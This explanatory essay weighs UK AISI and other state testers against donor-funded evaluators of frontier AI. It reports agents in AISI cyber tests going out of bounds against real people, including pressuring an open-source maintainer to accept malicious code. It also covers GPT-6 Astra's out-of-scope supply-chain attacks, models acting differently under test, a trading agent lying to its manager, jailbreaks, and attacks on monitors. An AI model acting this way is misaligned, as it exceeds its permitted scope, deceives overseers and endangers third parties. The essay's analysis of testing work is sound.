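# Government AI safety institutes and philanthropy as independent checkers of frontier AI developers

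## The claim that state testing makes donor-funded testing unnecessary

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. Several governments now run bodies that test such models for dangerous abilities, and donors pay nonprofit groups to do similar work. This overlap raises the question of what a donation adds if the state already tests the models.

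An evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, ran one on persuasion. According to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), a donor organisation's account of its own grants, FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when a user made it directly. Google then built its own manipulation evaluations, and Gemini's compliance on those topics fell by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge gave FAR.AI $500,000 and so has an interest in presenting the work favourably, but the example shows how an outside test can find a problem that the developer then addresses.

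Developers run tests like this themselves and publish some of the results. Outsiders want to check because a company is a poor judge of whether its own product is safe enough to release. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow their questions or sign off early. They also worry, less cynically, that close-knit teams talk themselves out of their doubts. Reading what the company publishes is not enough, because many important details are confidential, often for good reason. Developers accept part of this. Their association, the Frontier Model Forum, says outside assessment can confirm a company's safety claims, add independence of method, and supplement the company's own expertise.

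An independent checker is any body outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety claims, whoever pays. A state tester is an independent checker that belongs to a government, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the testing centre inside the American standards agency NIST (the US centre) or the European Union's AI Office. A donor-funded evaluator is a nonprofit checker funded mainly by grants, such as METR, which measures how capable models are when they work on their own. Both kinds of checker want to do pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model before release, while the developer can still fix what they find.

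Checkers need access to a model to test it. A developer can grant access under a voluntary agreement and withdraw it without legal penalty, or a statute can entitle the checker to demand access, information or action. The British and American bodies rely on voluntary agreements, as Founders Pledge notes, whereas EU law gives the AI Office binding powers from 2 August 2026.

### Who pays, and what "independent" means

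Testing of AI models can be funded in four ways. Taxes pay for state testers, and donations pay for most of what a group like METR does. A developer may also pay a fee to an evaluator it has chosen. Or, instead of cash, it may provide free access to its models or computing credits, which the evaluator would otherwise have to pay for.

Fees from the companies being assessed have a bad record elsewhere. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. A bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency took the securities to another, and the ratings stopped reflecting the risk. They write that frontier developers now likewise choose and pay for their own evaluations. They propose requiring developers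 to pay into a pool, which a separate administrator would use to hire evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a similar pool that the companies would set up themselves.

Organisations mix these sources in practice. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from people who work at frontier developers. But it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU AI Office, and it uses a large amount of free model access. Elizabeth Barnes, who heads METR, has listed that free access among the group's conflicting incentives.

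In one sense, "independent" means independent of the developer's money. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, sort evaluators by who controls the resources they rely on. They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because no provider can withdraw it at will during the funded period. They count credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control.

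Independence from the developer's permission is harder to get, because even a well-funded evaluator needs access to the model. This problem also affects embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer with too much control over their access, notes or records could undermine the assessment or its credibility. Kalkar and colleagues write that independent evaluation today relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies. Donations don't remove this dependence, and neither does government funding unless it comes with a statutory power.

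State testers are weak on independence from the government of the day, because ministers can cut their budgets, change their priorities or replace their leaders. Brundage and colleagues want auditors free from "commercial or political influence", and a government body has trouble avoiding political influence. Kalkar and colleagues say that whatever body licenses evaluators may also need insulation from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps.

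Donor-funded evaluators do better here, though they have political ties of their own. The policy writer Leicht observes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that many prominent evaluators share funders with the policy groups that lobby for more evaluation. Opponents of regulation can easily exploit this overlap.

### The redundancy argument

The case against further donations rests on four premises about state testers:

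1. Access: state testers see at least as much as nonprofit evaluators do.
2. Coverage: they examine the same risks.
3. Disclosure: they tell those who can act on the findings, including the public.
4. Durability: their money and their independence will last.

Therefore a further donation to a nonprofit evaluator adds little.

AISI's voluntary agreements, the EU AI Office's power to compel access and the September 2026 pledges by developers to host embedded evaluators all provide evidence on the access premise. METR's work provides evidence on coverage. The classified American tests under Executive Order 14409 are relevant to disclosure. The history of the US centre is relevant to durability, as is the White House request of September 2026 that developers withhold models from British testers.

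The conclusion depends on all four premises. If a state tester sees everything and tells nobody, a nonprofit that publishes its findings would clearly add something. But showing that one premise is false isn't enough to justify the donation. If a developer stops giving models to the state tester, it may well turn away the nonprofit in the same week, and the donor will have paid for a second checker that is idle whenever the first one is. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that a single event disables two safeguards at once. The value of a second checker depends heavily on how often the two fail together.

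This form of the argument combines claims that different writers make separately and for different purposes. On access and coverage, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues come closest in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), which compares nine inspection regimes in high-risk industries, including aviation, medical software and nuclear plant security. They found that public bodies took a larger part where information was sensitive, firms' claims were expensive to check, risks were uncertain and third parties could be harmed. All four conditions apply strongly to frontier AI, so they want public bodies directly involved in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require a full or partial view of a model's inner workings.

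The paper still leaves a role for private evaluators. A private market under public oversight could handle tests that only put questions to a model and read the answers, along with audits of a company's governance and security. The paper also acknowledges that the nine cases record who inspects what and do not measure how effective the inspection is, so they do not show that state inspection works better.

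*On the US AI Safety Institute*, a commentator's essay, also supports a strong public role, but for a different reason. It argues that the federal government should have a robust capacity of its own to find out what harm malicious people could do with frontier models, and it favors increasing the American institute's funding. It does not argue against donations either.

The conclusion of the redundancy argument, though not its premises, most closely resembles that of *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 forum post about companies. Developers have had stronger commercial reasons to spend on safety since the summer's "Hugging Face incident", in which OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company. The post argues that if developers are going to reach a certain level of effort anyway, some donated safety work may be mostly useless unless donors can pay for more than that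 level. The redundancy argument is very similar, with governments in place of companies.

### How strong the argument is

The most obvious reason to take the claim seriously is the scale of state funding. UK AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year, plus priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. Donors can also make large grants. Epoch AI's *Funders*, the donor list of a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, lists $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. That is less than a third of AISI's annual funding, and Epoch AI is mainly a research group. It is also unclear whether donors are a steadier source of money than governments. Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support for outside assessment unpredictable and insufficient.

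Security clearances matter at least as much. To judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, a tester may need information that governments share only with cleared staff. Developers already leave some details of these threats out of their public documents. Open Philanthropy, a major funder in this field, wrote in 2025 that outside evaluators faced significant limits on access and that rising security requirements would restrict it further. A government body with cleared staff and secure premises should face fewer of these obstacles than a small nonprofit.

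State testers are also more accountable to the public. They answer through ministers to a legislature, while a nonprofit answers to its board and, less formally, to its funders. Only a state tester can acquire a statutory power to compel access.

Brundage and colleagues, however, doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists or move at the industry's pace. They also object to giving one institution all the power of oversight, and prefer to spread the work among bodies with "different incentives, expertise, and failure modes". They recommend private auditors, both for-profit and nonprofit, under public supervision. Several coauthors work for evaluators that would gain from such a system, which is a reason to discount the recommendation a little, although the point about failure modes doesn't depend on who makes it.

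The state testers' own view is perhaps better evidence, since they have no obvious motive to promote other testers. NAAIMES (2026), the network of ten state institutes and offices that includes the British, American and EU bodies, calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to trusted adoption of advanced AI, and UK AISI repeats the point on its site. This counts against the coverage premise, but it doesn't show that donor funding is needed, because "third-party" includes commercial firms that a government could pay.

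Founders Pledge goes further, claiming that all three state bodies have to subcontract or rely on outside expertise to fulfil even their basic mandates. Two of its grants in the first half of 2026, to FAR.AI and Apart Research, paid for manipulation evaluations meant for the EU AI Office. It also gave $100,000 to a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, partly to defend AISI against weakening political support, which suggests that at least one donor does not believe state testing is durable. Founders Pledge has an incentive to find gaps because it is explaining its own grants. Still, if its description is even roughly right, some donations contribute to state testing rather than duplicate it.

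### Evaluation without regulation

A more radical objection, which applies to both state and donor-funded testing, is that tests achieve little unless some rule requires action on the results. The campaign group PauseAI makes this objection in *How AI Safety Evaluations & Benchmarks Can Aid in AI Governance*. It argues that regulation has to require evaluations because some companies do none and no common standard governs those that others do.

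Leicht thinks that testing without consequences may do harm, because each worrying result followed by an ordinary release gets people used to doing nothing. He argues that if evaluators' results show serious danger now, they should be calling loudly for a halt. If the results only show where the technology is heading, dramatic publicity uses up credibility that evaluators will need later. Some critics add that testing makes outsiders prove a model is dangerous, when the company should have to prove it is safe.

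When Leicht wrote, OpenAI's o1 model was current and no jurisdiction required a model to pass a particular test before release. Kalkar and colleagues report that, under newer laws, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, and California has created an official designation for verification bodies but does not require developers to use one. Neither law, as they describe them, makes release depend on a test result, so the core of the complaint still applies.

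Tests can still lead developers to fix problems when no law requires it. Google changed Gemini after FAR.AI's findings, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety issues that the British and American state testers had found before release. But the companies chose to make these fixes, which are weak evidence of what a company would do if a test result meant cancelling a profitable product. Another reply to the sceptics is that somebody has to develop the tests first, because legislators can hardly mandate a test that nobody yet knows how to run.

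If the sceptics are right, the redundancy argument's conclusion is true but its reasoning is wrong. An extra donation to an evaluator would add little, but so would extra tax money for a state tester, and a donor would do better to fund campaigns to change the law.

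## The UK AI Security Institute: state testing by voluntary agreement

AISI is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small government team under the technology investor Ian Hogarth. That November, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, relaunched the team as the AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park. According to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the institute was the first state-backed body to focus on the safety of advanced AI and had two dozen researchers three months after the launch.

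AISI's first agenda covered social harms as well as dangerous abilities. In one early experiment, its researchers asked a language model to suggest a career for a teenager who liked French and history. When they described the parents as affluent, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When they described the parents as less affluent, it did so only 13% of the time and usually recommended becoming a historian.

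On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and told it to concentrate on national security and crime. Ministers removed bias and freedom of speech from its agenda by announcement, without needing a vote in Parliament. AISI kept some of its social research and has since published studies of whether chatbots misinform voters and how the phrasing of a question makes a model more likely to flatter the user. But anyone who wants independent tests for class or sex bias can no longer rely on the British state to run them, so the coverage premise already has one gap.

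DSIT (2026) says in its annual report for 2025 to 2026 that AISI has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. The department has budgeted £240 million for the institute over the four financial years to 2029–30. That averages £60 million a year, a little below the £66 million that AISI gives as its annual funding, although the two figures may not cover the same spending. Four years of planned funding is an advantage for a research body, but the budget looks flat while good tests are getting more expensive. Models often achieve more when testers let them use more computing power on a task, so a low-budget test can understate what a model can do. AISI warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (quoted in MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

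### How a pre-deployment test proceeds

UK AISI tests models by agreement with their developers, because no British law requires developers to hand them over. According to UK AISI, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta agreed at Bletchley to collaborate on safety evaluations. More specific arrangements followed, including a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

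AISI said in 2024 that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model. It looks for those likely to match or exceed the best existing models, judging this roughly by the computing power used to train them.

The developer gives AISI access before release, and in cyber tests AISI can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. This lets it measure what the underlying model can do, whereas tests with the filters on mostly show how good the filters are. AISI staff also test the safeguards separately by trying to get past them.

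AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, sets out three levels of testing:

- **Light:** automated question sets and tasks. The tests take a few days, and the whole process, with quality checks and a written report, takes one to two weeks.
- **Standard:** staff tailor their methods to the model, devise new attacks and bring in some outside experts. AISI moves to this level if the light tests suggest a significant jump in a worrying ability. It takes one to two weeks.
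- **Elevated:** experts probe the model at length. AISI may also compare how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as a search engine. This can take several weeks.

AISI called this scheme an ideal it was still working towards, and said it was difficult to do rigorous work on a tight timetable before a release. The developer sets the release date, and under a voluntary agreement AISI cannot postpone it to finish an elevated test.

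AISI then gives its findings to the developer in private. According to the 2024 document, AISI "is not a regulator", does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for the decision to release. The developer decides whether and when to fix a problem or release the model.

AISI's feedback is probably most useful on safeguards, where it can give the developer a working attack to block. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a single method of getting round the model's safeguards across many requests. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find such a jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Nobody can say how much of this improvement came from AISI's feedback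 and how much from the developers' own work.

The last step is publication, for some results only.

AISI's work supports the access premise fairly well as far as depth goes. In July 2026 it described attacking the internal monitors that frontier developers use to watch their own models, which goes far beyond putting questions to a finished product. But AISI has no right to that access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI relies entirely on the developers' goodwill, and it lost its early access for 17 days that autumn after a request from the White House. The premise is therefore roughly true of what AISI sees in an ordinary month, but a donor deciding whether to keep funding a second evaluator also has to consider the months when access is interrupted.

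### The simulated network attack

AISI does much of its cyber testing on ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. A full attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to a summary in AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second to succeed, in 2 of 10 attempts. By AISI's update of 13 May, Mythos had reportedly reached 6 of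 10, a figure from Tech Jack Solutions' trade brief *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*.

With only ten attempts, the gap between two completions and three means nothing, and even a rise from three to six could be partly luck. The firmer finding is that models had begun to finish an attack that none had finished before. The Decoder notes that the range had no active defenders or security monitoring, so models faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms.

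In response, AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike the earlier range, Zero Energy had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December 2026 AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it.

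Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error in the test gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The network also had no human defenders, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other differences from real corporate systems, such as the lack of any cloud services. The test is therefore poor evidence that AI can break into any well-defended company, but better evidence of how quickly models are improving.

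The state has two advantages over a nonprofit here. The first is funding. A small nonprofit could easily afford a successful run, which cost a median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but it would find it harder to fund five months of specialist work on a range that was beaten on the first attempt. The second is that more companies would feel obliged to read the state's advice, even if a nonprofit wrote the same thing. The NCSC published its own post alongside the results, urging British organisations to reassess their defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists the practical steps it recommended.

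### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026 AISI was comparing an existing range with a new one in 122 runs with seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and had given the models open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

In 10 of the runs, models working as autonomous agents temporarily turned from the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

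Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. It tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press one of the project's maintainers to approve it. A human maintainer refused. Agents also sent real people messages, some of which contained harmful code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it conceded that several cases came close and that preventing harm in them depended on human vigilance.

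The unsanctioned activity started on 25 July, when nobody was watching the runs live. AISI's security staff noticed it on 28 July, after general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

AISI accepts part of the blame. Some instructions were faulty and led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by permitted means. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid real targets, which OpenAI points out in its own account. The software developer Simon Willison was harsher, calling it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and disabled filters attacked real targets. He has a point, because AISI admits that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. But AISI says that the instructions explain only part of the behaviour, since some agents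 went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

The incident shows that a tester can cause the kind of harm it exists to prevent. Any evaluator, government or private, takes a similar risk when it runs a capable model without filters, and every additional evaluator adds another place where something can go wrong. A donor who funds one should ask how it contains the models it tests before asking about its research agenda. AISI has since tightened its controls, and it ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access.

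AISI announced that it intended to have METR independently review the incident, although in August the two were still settling the review's scope. The redundancy argument treats nonprofits as a second check on companies, but here a nonprofit would be checking the state. Another office of the same government would have been a less convincing reviewer. A commercial firm could do such a review, but AISI chose an organisation funded mainly by grants.

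### The test of GPT-6 Astra

Two months later AISI reported on a test of this kind of behaviour, run in a simulation that touched no live systems. The test examined whether a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, again with the cyber filters off, would carry out a supply-chain attack on targets outside the limited scope of its assigned security task. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims by corrupting software they rely on.

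According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never carried out such an attack and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, but Astra's rate was 29.2%. Unclear instructions had been one explanation for the July incident, so AISI tried again with a clearer wording that limited the task to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

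Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

AISI's main reservation is that the model may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. A model might act more recklessly if the situation seems unreal, or more carefully if it seems to be a test. The 29.2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, especially as OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block it. The comparison between models is more reliable, unless Astra is better than its predecessors at detecting a simulation.

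By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in the company's own tests of realistic browsing and office work, the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful unauthorised actions. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, gives figures from one simulation of 54,218 tasks, in which Astra drew 34 serious flags and Sol drew 73. Both sets of results can be right, because a model may behave better than its predecessor in office work and worse when told to break into systems. Someone who saw only OpenAI's tests would have missed the worse behaviour.

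This is strong support for independent testing and, unusually, fairly strong support for the redundancy argument as well. A state tester got early access to the model, examined a risk on which the developer's own results were reassuring, and reported a figure for a named model. For this risk, a donor would need a good reason to pay for the same test again, beyond the usual scientific need for replication.

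### Who decides what the public learns

AISI publishes only part of what it finds, and says that its results often contain sensitive material. Its 2024 policy restricts the release of proprietary, sensitive and national-security information, and it keeps its detailed methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. Some of this secrecy is clearly right, since publishing a full account of how a model helps with a biological weapon would be dangerous. But outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the 30 or so tested models produced alarming results that stayed private.

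The policy mentions no right for a developer to delay or edit the findings. A developer still has some leverage over AISI, because it is the obvious party to say which information is proprietary and it can decline to share its next model if it dislikes a publication. There is no public evidence that a developer has used this leverage to soften a result, but such pressure would usually leave none.

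AISI is closer still to ministers, because it is part of a government department and no statute guarantees it the final say. The prime minister saw the Zero Energy findings before publication, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report. That is normal for findings with security implications, and nothing suggests that anyone altered them, but an evaluator outside government would not have had to show them to him.

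Timing matters more in practice, because customers could already be using both models when AISI's findings came out. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and AISI published its supply-chain findings on 28 September. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but the Zero Energy results came out two weeks after the model's public release.

AISI has become more open. Its first published results, in May 2024, used colours in place of the tested models' names, as a copy of the post shows, but it now routinely names both model and developer. It also promptly reported its own July incident, which Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered on 4 August, a week after the alert.

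The disclosure premise is about half right. The developer and the government, who are best placed to act on a finding, hear about it early, but the public hears later and is told less. AISI is also cautious about drawing conclusions from its evidence. It did not frame its Frontier AI Trends Report, a survey of two years of testing, as policy recommendations to the government. Unlike a nonprofit, a civil servant generally can't say that a model should stay off the market.

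### Money between the institute and donors

The redundancy argument treats taxes and donations as separate streams of money. In Britain they mix.

Besides testing, AISI has more than £15 million to give in grants. One programme offered researchers up to £200,000 each for work on making society more resilient to AI, and AISI announced 20 recipients in April 2025. A larger one, the Alignment Project, funds research on how to make AI systems behave as their makers intend. By February 2026 it had chosen 60 projects and had £27 million in total funding, including contributions from partners. The partners at its launch in July 2025 included the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, but also Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business.

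A donor to such a fund gets help from AISI's scientists in choosing projects, and the state gets more research for its money. But the donor gives up some independence from government, and Anthropic, a frontier developer, is backing a fund run by the institute that tests its models. This conflict of interest is milder than it would be if Anthropic paid for tests of its own models, since the money goes to outside researchers, but METR, for one, refuses financial ties of this kind.

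The state has also funded groups that donors support. In 2024 AISI paid Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about how soon AI might automate their work. Such groups have also helped AISI, which drew on METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research for its demonstrations at the Bletchley summit. METR contributed unpublished work on agents that attempt phishing attacks. Apollo built a simulated stock trader that acted on an illegal tip 70% of the time and frequently lied about it to its manager. A new state tester could not have produced all this in a few months without the groundwork that others had already paid for.

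AISI's largest contribution to nonprofits may be software. It wrote Inspect, a framework for running and scoring tests, and made it free for anyone to use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including in the United States. In June 2026 AISI released more of its internal tools. A small evaluator can therefore spend its grants on designing tests instead of building the software to run them. However, a serious fault in Inspect could mislead a state tester and a nonprofit in the same way, so two evaluations that agree may be less independent than they look.

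Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should avoid becoming a research funder, because its technical staff are its scarcest asset and should do work that only they can do. If ministers took that advice, donors would have more to pay for. AISI already does not try to cover everything. It said in 2024 that it picks areas where government has special expertise and where its work "will not be duplicative to efforts elsewhere". The strongest evidence against the coverage premise is that AISI chose its programme partly on the basis of what others were already doing, and some of that work was funded by donations.

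## September 2026: the White House asks developers to withhold models from British testers

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). AISI had tested earlier Mythos models that spring and summer, but Anthropic did not give it this one. In its announcement, quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". It said it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad as quickly as possible.

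AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap that month in a letter to a parliamentary committee. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, AISI wrote that Anthropic had "made clear" at the release that no organisation outside the United States had access. De Zoete played down the loss, replying that AISI still had pre-release access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

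A possible reason for the gap emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official, both unnamed. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates the White House's cybersecurity policy. The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and justified going first by saying, "Because they're American companies".

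A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Both companies declined to comment and the White House did not reply. The British government said only that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies.

The White House very probably made the request. The evidence comes from anonymous sources, but they include officials of two governments, and the American official defended the policy. Much less is known about the request's terms, because nobody has published its text, its date or how long a US review would take. The request may not explain why Mythos 5.1 is missing. Politico wrote that Anthropic "appears" to have complied so far, but Anthropic had restricted the model more than three weeks before anyone reported a request.

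The American reasoning has some merit. A state reduces a real risk by fixing its own systems before others receive a dangerous model, and Australia had disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health portal in June. But AISI belongs to a close ally, and its tests help establish how dangerous the model is. The timing was also awkward for Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, who had met Donald Trump at the United Nations two days before the Politico story and used the trip to promote AISI as a leader in AI safety.

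### The Astra test in the same month

AISI published its supply-chain test of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, four days after Politico's report. AISI must have had the model before OpenAI began to release it on 3 September, so it could publish the test without any new access. The publication therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI had ignored the White House.

This test is harder to reconcile with the official's statement to Politico that an American review had been the policy for "every new frontier model". US testers may have finished with Astra before OpenAI shared it with AISI, or the policy may have been newer or looser than the official claimed, but no source establishes which.

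A request to wait is milder than a ban because, if the Americans work quickly, AISI can still test a model before its release and lose only some time. If they are slow, or the developer starts selling the model in the United States in the meantime, AISI's test comes too late to influence the release. American organisations were already using Mythos 5.1 while AISI waited.

### What the minister announced on 12 October

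Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He said the government had been working with Washington and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release.

"Retain" suggests AISI never lost access, but NDTV Profit, carrying Bloomberg's report, called the outcome a reversal of US policy, and Infosecurity Magazine wrote that AISI had resumed testing. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed any loss beyond Mythos 5.1. A count of 17 days without early access matches the time from Bloomberg's confirmation on 25 September to Narayan's speech. For Mythos 5.1, the gap lasted at least six weeks and may not have closed, since coverage of the speech does not mention AISI receiving that model.

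The only model Narayan named, Gemini 4 Argon, is also odd evidence because it comes from Google, while the press had reported a request to OpenAI and Anthropic. He gave a general assurance about those two companies but no example from either. AISI's later pre-release test of GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence on OpenAI.

Britain got its assurance through lobbying. Narayan credited a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the talks at the United Nations. He did not announce a treaty or contract to prevent a repeat. When reporters asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was very confident AISI could test the latest generation of models.

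### How a third party can interrupt a voluntary agreement

In September the pressure to withhold models came from the White House, though a developer might also drop a voluntary agreement because it dislikes what the tester publishes. There is no report of a quarrel between AISI and either company, and AISI said it was talking with Anthropic daily.

enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek report that relays Politico's story at length, describes the companies' dilemma. They could withhold models from AISI or risk displeasing the White House. Displeasing the White House might have been expensive, since earlier in the year the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A company that remembers that episode has good reason to treat a polite request as the step before an order.

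AISI's budget and technical skill could not protect it from the White House's request. The redundancy argument holds only if the state tester keeps its access, and AISI's access depended on relations between the British and US governments, which a donor can neither predict nor influence.

Donor-funded evaluators work under similar agreements, and one based in London would have lost access to Mythos 5.1 at the same time, because Anthropic excluded every organisation outside the United States. The reported request did not cover American nonprofits. But it is unclear from the coverage whether METR or any other American nonprofit was in the "set of U.S. organizations" that had Mythos 5.1, or whether such groups kept their pre-release access to other models in those weeks. It is therefore unknown whether this was a common-cause failure for state and donor-funded testers.

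The episode suggests that a donor who wants a backup in case AISI loses access should consider where the second evaluator is based. An American nonprofit would have had a chance of keeping Mythos 5.1. But the US government could still limit its work. If Washington again restricted models to American citizens, a nonprofit with foreign staff might have the model but be unable to let those staff use it.

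### The new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

In the same speech, Narayan promised changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. The changes would help the government identify serious AI incidents and near misses, and make sure somebody could review them properly.

Nuala Polo, who leads UK policy work at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, told IT Pro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also feared that a duty to report incidents might fall only on the operators of essential services, who would be the victims, and not on the companies whose models caused the harm.

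A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry are to follow. The amendment made Polo's complaint about the lack of any new power out of date. Her point about obligations holds up better, because much of what developers would have to do depends on regulations that ministers have yet to write.

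Commentators disagree about how far the clause reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as a broad power over AI companies anywhere in the world. On her reading, ministers could inspect a company, test its systems, require it to run its own tests, and impose sanctions if it refused. A foreign developer could fall within the Bill as a critical supplier if a British energy company or data centre uses its model.

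Miller, the technology chief of an AI security company, gives a narrower account in *Cyber security*, writing that the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her.

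These readings may be compatible, since Smith concentrates on what ministers could demand and Miller on what would trigger a demand. Under either reading, the clause would probably not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1. A power triggered by an incident comes too late for pre-deployment testing, and one that reaches developers through British customers would have little effect on a model that no British customer has yet.

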